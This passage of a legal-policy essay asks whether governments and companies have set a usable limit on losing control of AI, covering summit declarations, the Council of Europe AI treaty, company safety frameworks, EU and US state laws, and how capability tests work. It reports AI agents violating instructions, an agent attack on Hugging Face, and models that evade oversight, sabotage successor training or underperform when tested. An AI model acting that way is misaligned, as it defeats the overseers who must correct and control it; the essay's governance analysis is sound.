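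The United States rejected the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz report. The administration had already taken this position in June, when it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and a senior official told governments not to approach AI mainly through restrictions, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this leaves the White House alone, since even Xi Jinping takes a different position.

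Kratsios objected to what other governments wanted to do about AI, especially internationally, but he did not say that AI was harmless or that people could never lose control of it. The American and Russian positions are alike in this respect, and both resemble Judge Eicke's argument in the Swiss case that States had agreed on the climate goal without agreeing to let anyone else supervise them.

One invited speaker, Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, warned against describing the danger through science-fiction imagery and fear-based narratives. He considered unequal access to powerful AI a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He proposed more openness, including compulsory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do.

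The United States and China have found some common ground on AI incidents. Before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was writing about a narrow deal on AI incidents. An arrangement of the kind Bessent described would mean that both governments take the danger seriously enough to warn each other. But it would apply after something had gone wrong, and it would not set how safe AI systems must be or bind any European State.

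The broadest discussion took place in Geneva in July, when delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes in the official summary, which include unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Loss of control is not on that list. A chairs' summary also carries little legal weight, because it records what was discussed rather than what governments agreed to do. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for red lines, which adds moral authority but does not commit States to anything. The Dialogue's next session is due in New York in May 2027.

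An older UN text, the Global Digital Compact of 2024, is more useful to an applicant. In it, as the United Nations panel quotes it, governments recognised the need "to ensure human oversight of technology" in ways that advance human rights. Every Council of Europe member is also a UN member. The wording covers technology in general and does not say how much oversight is enough, but it describes a result States are supposed to achieve, which the Bletchley Declaration hardly does.

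### A scientific panel without government approval

The Swiss judges treated climate change as grave largely because of the IPCC's findings. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The panel found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will not violate their instructions. It added that evidence is accumulating that some already do.

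The absence of a guarantee proves little by itself, since no engineer can absolutely guarantee that a bridge will stand. The observed violations matter more. UN News' *'The science is here'* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." An applicant would probably quote that sentence early to show that the danger was known.

Governments can dismiss the AI panel's report more easily than an IPCC summary. A State that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary can hardly call it alarmist in court, but governments do not approve the AI panel's text. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and they broadly agree with the text but are not expected to endorse every point. A disclaimer adds that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

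This independence also keeps governments from weakening findings before publication and lets the panel issue short briefs during the year when something changes. IPCC assessments take several years, which would be far too slow for AI.

A more serious difference is access to the facts. Climate scientists can measure ocean temperatures without relying on oil companies for data. According to the panel, AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. A court that relied on the panel would therefore rely indirectly on what the companies had disclosed.

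The UN panel and the IPCC are both meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so neither sets a limit. Governments put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement and then asked the IPCC to report on what that much warming would do. If governments had finished their work on the Seoul thresholds, they could now ask the UN panel how close the leading models are to crossing them. Governments have not proposed a limit, and the panel's first full report, due in 2027, cannot supply one.

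### A European treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty comes from the same organisation as the European Convention on Human Rights, so the European Court of Human Rights could easily cite it.

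Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires them to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, in proportion to the severity and probability of the harm. They must also assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with these values.

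That last provision comes closest to a red line, but it only requires each State to consider whether a ban is needed, and each State decides for itself which uses are incompatible. A State that carefully examined self-replicating AI and concluded that no ban was necessary would have complied with the treaty.

The treaty also has large exceptions. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, which build nearly all frontier models, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other appropriate measures. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI system could escape during this kind of research, so much of the treaty's relevance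 to loss of control depends on how broadly governments interpret that last condition.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) calls the Framework Convention the only binding international treaty on AI. The paper leaves the treaty out of its comparison because the treaty doesn't mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, and because it addresses AI systems in general without singling out the most capable models.

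The treaty is binding only on States that have ratified it, and signing it is not enough. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year. A lawyer would have to check whether it is in force for a particular State before relying on it as an obligation, though the Court could still consider it as a sign of where European law is heading.

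### What national rules cover

The European Court of Human Rights considers practice within States as well as their declarations, so the study by Schwab and colleagues is the most useful evidence so far. They studied 19 countries and territories and the European Union, which they call AI middle powers, meaning jurisdictions that matter for AI but host no frontier developer. Four of the countries (France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) belong to the Council of Europe.

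The researchers reviewed laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to the end of July 2026 and recorded each relevant provision separately. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search had found nothing. They counted provisions about loss of control even in documents about AI in general, so they were unlikely to miss many.

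Only eleven of the study's provisions on risk assessment mention loss of control. Five of these apply before a model's release, all in EU instruments. Only four provisions cover testing whether people can stop or override a system, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. Just 22% of all the provisions in the study are in binding law.

The study covers 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern the resulting harm. All but one of the prohibitions in the European Union, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly from sources far removed from those a judge at the European Court of Human Rights would consult.

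The few prohibitions differ in kind as well. Schwab and colleagues found four ways of addressing this one risk:

| Where | What the rule addresses |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people |
| New South Wales | Self-replication, and switches that stop a system in real time |
| India | Critical actions that an AI system takes without human approval |
| European Union | The developer's decision to proceed despite the risk |

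No two of the four rules share a threshold or a trigger, and no prohibition in the study takes effect at a defined level of capability. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital copies itself to a second server to keep working during a power cut, without deceiving anyone or harming a patient. The New South Wales rule would be relevant, but the Emirati one probably would not. These governments have similar concerns, but a judge could not derive a common standard from their rules.

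Enforcement is weakest for the most strongly worded rules. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name no way to detect a breach. Most of the official institutes that test AI models cannot act on what they find. The British AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory powers over them. For Switzerland, which lost the climate case, the study lists no provisions on assessing the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI, testing the models or reporting serious incidents.

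Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely cannot provide the material for an international agreement on red lines. That seems right for the provisions they examined, but they excluded defence and national security, where governments may have stricter unpublished rules. They also examined only four countries, a small part of the Council of Europe, although EU law extends the evidence to 25 more. A missing law doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern, since a parliament may share the concern but not have legislated yet.

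### How much consensus there is

The following table places the official texts and meetings alongside the 1992 climate convention.

| | Does the danger exist? | Must States prevent it? | Where is the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (1992) | Yes | Yes | Only "dangerous" interference |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes, including problems of control | Only a general wish for safe AI | None |
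| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Yes, including evasion of oversight | In part, through safeguards with companies | Promised but not delivered |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Risks of technology in general | Human oversight of technology | None |
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for these risks | Left to each State |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | Yes, but scientists speak, not States | Outside its mandate | Outside its mandate |
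| Geneva Dialogue summary (2026) | Not a main theme | General calls for cooperation | None |
| Security Council meeting (2026) | Broadly accepted | Members disagree about who should act and how | None |
| US-China arrangement (2026) | Yes, for incidents | Notification at most | None |

Agreement that a danger exists is quite strong in Europe. Ten of the Council of Europe's 46 members individually signed the Bletchley Declaration, and nine signed the Seoul statement. The European Union signed both, and if its signature counts for all its members, the total for each text is 31. The remaining 15, including Norway and Serbia, signed neither. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece also made a joint statement to the Security Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as recognising significant risks from irresponsible use of AI, a phrase that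 fits misuse better than loss of control.

There is less evidence of agreement that States must prevent a loss of control. An applicant would have to infer it from the safeguards mentioned in Seoul, the general commitment to human oversight in the Global Digital Compact, and European rules such as the EU's AI Act. That inference is plausible, and no European government has argued that losing control of AI would be acceptable. But hardly any of these texts impose a duty that a government could breach by doing nothing.

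Governments have not agreed on a limit, although they tried to after the Seoul summit. The few national rules take different approaches.

Eicke thought that even the consensus on climate was far from enough to narrow the margin of appreciation. An applicant in an AI case would have weaker evidence of consensus and would have to rely more on the gravity of the threat, which was the judges' other ground in the Swiss case. Scientists disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are, but they largely agree about how bad those outcomes would be.

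I expect the existing agreement to support a narrower margin on whether a State must aim to prevent loss of control at all. A European government that had signed at Bletchley and Seoul and then ignored the subject would be in a weak position. But if a State chose to prevent only permanent and worldwide loss of control, and to tolerate escapes that cost billions to contain, no text governments have agreed on so far would clearly show that it was aiming too low.

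European governments could fill that gap without waiting for the United States or China. The Committee of Ministers, which represents all 46 Council of Europe member states, regularly adopts recommendations on human rights, and the European Court of Human Rights often cites them. A recommendation that defined loss of control and stated what level of it is unacceptable would not be binding, but it would be better evidence of a European consensus than anything produced in Bletchley, Seoul or New York.

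## Company capability thresholds and the laws built on them

The governments that met at Seoul never produced their thresholds, but several companies have written their own. On 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, 16 AI companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These are voluntary, but they go further than any government declaration in that each company promised to give up a model it could not make safe enough.

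### What the companies promised

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models are to them;
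3. explain which safeguards will keep the risks within the thresholds;
4. continue with a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the thresholds, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that no model should be able to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there for a month, because that would be intolerable. Its testers then find that a new model can do this. The company may still release the model if it adds safeguards, such as blocking access to cloud accounts, and concludes that they reduce the risk enough. If no safeguard works, it has to abandon the model.

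The company chooses its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and align the thresholds with international agreements that its government has joined. No such agreement limits loss of control. In the example, a company could replace "a month" with "a year" and still keep its promise. It can also define a threshold by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting where people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached it.

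Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, called these thresholds "red lines" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They are weaker than red lines in the usual sense because a company may cross one if it has good enough safeguards. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would have to add regulation.

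The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the original 16. It does not list IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

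Not every company set a threshold for loss of control. METR lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats for Meta, and only cyberattacks and biological threats for the Emirati company G42. A company could therefore publish the kind of framework promised at Seoul without addressing loss of control.

### How three companies describe loss of control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address loss of control, but they measure different things.

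Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty therefore counts against the model, much as it does against a reactor design in nuclear licensing.

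Google DeepMind's response to this threshold is milder than the threshold's wording suggests. The company treats it as an early level, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk and, if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can keep developing the model in the meantime, provided it considers its security adequate.

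OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, has no threshold for loss of control as such. It treats self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", which the company studies but does not yet track against set thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, does cover loss of control, in three tiers. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

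OpenAI attaches no specific response to any of these tiers. It weighs the remaining risk and does not deploy the model if it finds that risk unacceptable. It describes the tiers as exploratory, except for the aspects that concern self-improvement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets a threshold that depends on how people use an AI system as well as what it can do. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people. It applies if such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. For example, a model might secretly change how its successor is trained.

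This definition of the danger is sensible because it covers a model's opportunities as well as its capabilities. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

Self-replication, which appears in both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, has become less prominent in company policies. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described required stronger safeguards. OpenAI made replication a research category in April 2025. Google DeepMind's current framework has no threshold for it. The companies may be right that a fairly weak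 model does little damage by copying itself, but a State that adopted their thresholds unchanged as its legal goal would leave out one of the dangers that scientists most want it to prohibit.

### Thresholds with numbers in them

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. They worry that such systems could improve one another faster than people can check them. These thresholds are more like the 1.5°C limit because two of the companies use figures.

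| | Trigger | Main response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of AI | Stronger security, monitoring and testing, and reports with outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
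| Google DeepMind | AI has "substantially" accelerated progress, or could do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An internal "governance function" |

A threefold speedup in AI research would meet Anthropic's threshold if AI was plausibly the cause, but not OpenAI's test of speed, which requires a factor of five. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold speedup is "substantial".

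The gap between these figures is larger than it looks, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. On the same assumptions, five years of progress in one would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures progress in model generations, but the two companies are clearly not enforcing the same limit.

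Anthropic has also had trouble defining its own threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". It introduced the current kind of threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays the same.

A number does not help much if the party it binds can choose the number, the baseline and the method of measurement. AI companies set their own thresholds and control the only means of measuring whether they have reached them, which is not true of the 1.5°C limit.

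Outside checks are uneven. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's current version, identifies several improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for certifying its own compliance. Outside evaluators had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but none had tested self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within the company in November 2026. This gives outsiders better access to the facts, but OpenAI's leadership still decides whether the company is complying.

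### OpenAI reaches a "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt development faced its first real test in the summer of 2026, over the threshold for cyberattacks. The promise has the same wording for self-improvement.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, only "High", one level below. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the Critical rating might require a more severe kind of attack,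 and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. In early August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and paused many other tasks, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

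OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed an important product, isolated its training systems better and expanded its monitoring, at what it describes as great cost. But the halt was partial, and it ended when OpenAI was satisfied with safeguards it had designed and tested itself. A nuclear operator in the same position would have needed a regulator's consent to restart.

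The company can also reorganise the staff who apply its thresholds. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic originally made the firmest promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It kept this commitment through several policy revisions and dropped it on 24 February 2026.

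Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

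Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

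Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless or secretive. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this situation, which is arguably also when the public most needs someone to slow down. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

The old commitment also had a weakness, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but that ruling out that possibility was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A promise to stop at a threshold is worth less if the company can no longer tell with confidence whether its models have reached it.

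On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it refers to progress the company observes "or expects". A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

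Counting expected progress is useful for a legal goal because safeguards take time to build and a court would prefer a State to act before the danger arrives. It also requires more judgement, since nobody can measure a model that does not exist. Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to carry out the measures it had planned, but does not by itself oblige it to stop. If the company withholds important information from the public version of its risk report on such models, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report.

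A week later, critics replied in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments.

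Anthropic's reasoning has some basis, since a State can bind a company's competitors and the company cannot. But every developer could use the same argument, and then none would have to stop. Anthropic's rivals have similar exceptions, although the promise made at Seoul contained no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if this matches what others apply to similar models.

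States have argued in climate cases that their own emissions make little difference to the world's climate. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument from Switzerland, holding that each State has its own share of responsibility. A State that relied entirely on company frameworks would be relying on promises that allow for the same excuse.

### The European Union: a general duty and a company's criteria

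Legislators have since turned parts of these frameworks into law. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious, large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Like the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this figure only determines what regulators examine.

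The EU AI Act does not define an acceptable risk of losing control. Its preamble only repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

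The Code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories must then define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires these tiers to be measurable and at least one to be a tier "that has not been reached by the model". This last requirement is a good way to keep a qualitative goal up to date, because a company whose model has reached every existing tier has to define a new one.

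The signatory also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines loss of control in almost the same words as the Code, compares the model with its own three tiers, and reaches what it calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence.

These duties seem similar to the Seoul commitments, with more paperwork. The main difference is that the European Commission can now challenge a company's judgement, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

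EU law therefore sets the general goal of mitigating systemic risks and leaves the company to propose the level. The Commission could reject a company's criteria as too lenient, much as a nuclear regulator can reject a safety demonstration. But it would have no official standard for how much control is enough, and the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Unlike a nuclear operator, a provider does not need a licence before it releases a model, so the Commission may have to act after millions of people have started to use it. The Commission's powers are four months old, and it is not yet clear how far it will go in overruling a company's judgement.

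The Act binds the 27 EU countries, which leaves 19 members of the Council of Europe outside it, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

### California: follow your own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" (quoted by METR) and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models capable of posing a catastrophic risk, but the state does not approve those thresholds.

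The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition sets a threshold for severity but does not specify what probability of such harm is too high.

SB 53 thus requires a company to comply with the limits in its own framework. This is still an important change from Seoul, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But a company can also change its framework. Suppose it promises not to release any model that can evade its monitoring, and then builds one. Releasing that model would break the law, but the company may release it lawfully if it first weakens the promise, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification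 within 30 days.

Companies can also decide which promises go into the legal document. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so it still applies to voluntary promises to some extent. But a broken promise is easier to punish if it is in the document that the law requires the company to obey.

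A company that sets itself a demanding threshold takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The law could therefore make frameworks more reliable but less ambitious. But publication lets journalists, customers and competitors compare the frameworks, and a company might be embarrassed to have the weakest.

### New York: the standard that was removed

New York's RAISE Act nearly set a goal itself. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm broadly meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways by an AI model.

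This qualitative protective goal stated how serious the harm had to be, but used the word "unreasonable" instead of a number for the acceptable probability. A company could not have met it just by following its own framework, because a court could have found that the framework allowed too much risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow their own frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

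American courts have long applied the word "unreasonable" to cars, medicines and machinery. A supporter of the amendments could fairly object that "unreasonable risk" was too vague for a technology that even its developers do not fully understand, and that a company could not know in advance whether a release was legal. But courts can compare a manufacturer's precautions with those of its competitors, ask what a safer design would have cost, and hear experts on both sides. For loss of control, the comparison with competitors would help less, since the whole industry might be taking too much risk. A court would then need evidence from outside the companies about whether people can still direct, correct and shut down the models.

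## Testing whether "no loss of control" is being met

Nobody can measure control over an AI model directly, because until a model challenges it, control that would fail looks the same as control that would hold. Testers instead start from a disaster they want to prevent and test whether the model has the abilities it would need to cause it. Most published figures relevant to loss of control come from some version of this procedure, so anyone presenting such a figure to a court should know where the procedure loses information.

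### From the goal to a test

The procedure is a chain with six links. For an AI system that copies itself, it could look like this:

| Link | For self-replication |
|---|---|
| Goal | People keep control over AI systems |
| Harmful scenario | A model copies itself to rented servers and makes new copies faster than people can delete them |
| Capabilities | Getting money and computers, obtaining its own weights, installing itself elsewhere, staying online |
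| Test | Simulated versions of these tasks in a sealed environment |
| Trigger | The model succeeds at more than half of the tasks |
| Response | The developer isolates the weights, adds monitoring or halts development |

The scenario is much narrower than the goal. A regulator who concentrates on escapes to rented servers will miss a model that stays in its developer's data centre and secretly gives its own experiments priority. Adding scenarios helps, but the list has no natural end. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail.

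A list of capabilities leaves out propensity and opportunity, the other conditions for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues therefore call capabilities sources of risk, not risks. The list can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may be able to buy an ability that testers found it lacked. For example, a model that fails a cloud company's identity check could pay a person to pass it.

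Testers have to simulate the cloud company, since letting a model spread across the real internet would be the accident they want to prevent. They also tend to test the steps needed to spread separately. If a model completes each of four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. Reporting only the results for separate steps therefore makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But if testers run only the complete sequence, they may see only failures until the model can do almost everything, leaving little time to react.

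The model may also recognise that it is in a simulation and deliberately underperform, in which case every step after this link relies on a false result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts such behaviour among the major practical challenges to safety testing.

Next, someone has to choose the score that counts as a trigger. A cutoff of 50% would be arbitrary, and a model might score 48% one week and 52% the next. A cautious regulator would set the trigger well below the level that seems dangerous, as the scientists in Venice proposed with their early-warning thresholds, and accept some false alarms.

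The response can come late, because a company that tests a model shortly before release may have been using it internally for months. The chosen safeguards may also be too weak. A capability test cannot show this, because it does not estimate how much harm would follow with and without those safeguards.

### The more exact the line, the less it tracks the danger

More exact definitions, which a lawyer would naturally ask for here, have a drawback that AI researchers have explained in interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that automates AI research. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from the rest of the industry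 and from non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, and even supporters saw problems. Almost all favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent, such as compulsory reporting, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds.

One participant, a forecasting researcher, explained the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it addresses. Field and colleagues call this the specification problem.

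Suppose a treaty says that no AI system may improve itself without human approval. This is close to what people fear, but it is hard to say what counts as self-improvement, since, as one participant pointed out, ordinary programming tools already optimise code automatically. A more precise treaty might instead say that no model may score above 60% on a particular set of AI research tasks. Anyone with access to the model can check that. But a company could build a model that scores 59% and is excellent at kinds of research the tasks leave out, while another company's harmless model might score 70% because the answers had leaked into its training data. The rule would also make the score a less reliable measure of danger, since companies would have a reason to keep their scores just below the limit.

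Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies the same trade-off when asking under what conditions States should relax a treaty that limits AI development. A good condition should be accurate, meaning it captures whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when it has been met. Finke finds that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, because progress in safety research is hard to determine unambiguously.

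The interviews are weak evidence of how common each opinion is, because only one in seven of the invited researchers took part, the sample was not random, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic. But the argument about specification does not depend on how many people hold it, and the example of the 60% score suggests it is right.

The trade-off between exact wording and wording close to the danger is not equally severe for every red line. "No copy of the weights on a computer outside the operator's control" is fairly exact and still fairly close to the danger, but nobody has found wording that does both for self-improvement. A legislator can also use an exact test only to decide what inspectors examine, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules.

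One participant also worried about timing, saying that a line drawn too early could hold back useful development and one drawn too late would be useless. A former employee of a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A judge might count that in their favour, because a crude rule that treats every company alike is easier to defend in court than a sophisticated one that only its authors can apply.

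Most thresholds are currently vague. Jackson and colleagues find that existing definitions are "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Their example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right concern but gives no quantity that a regulator could enforce consistently.

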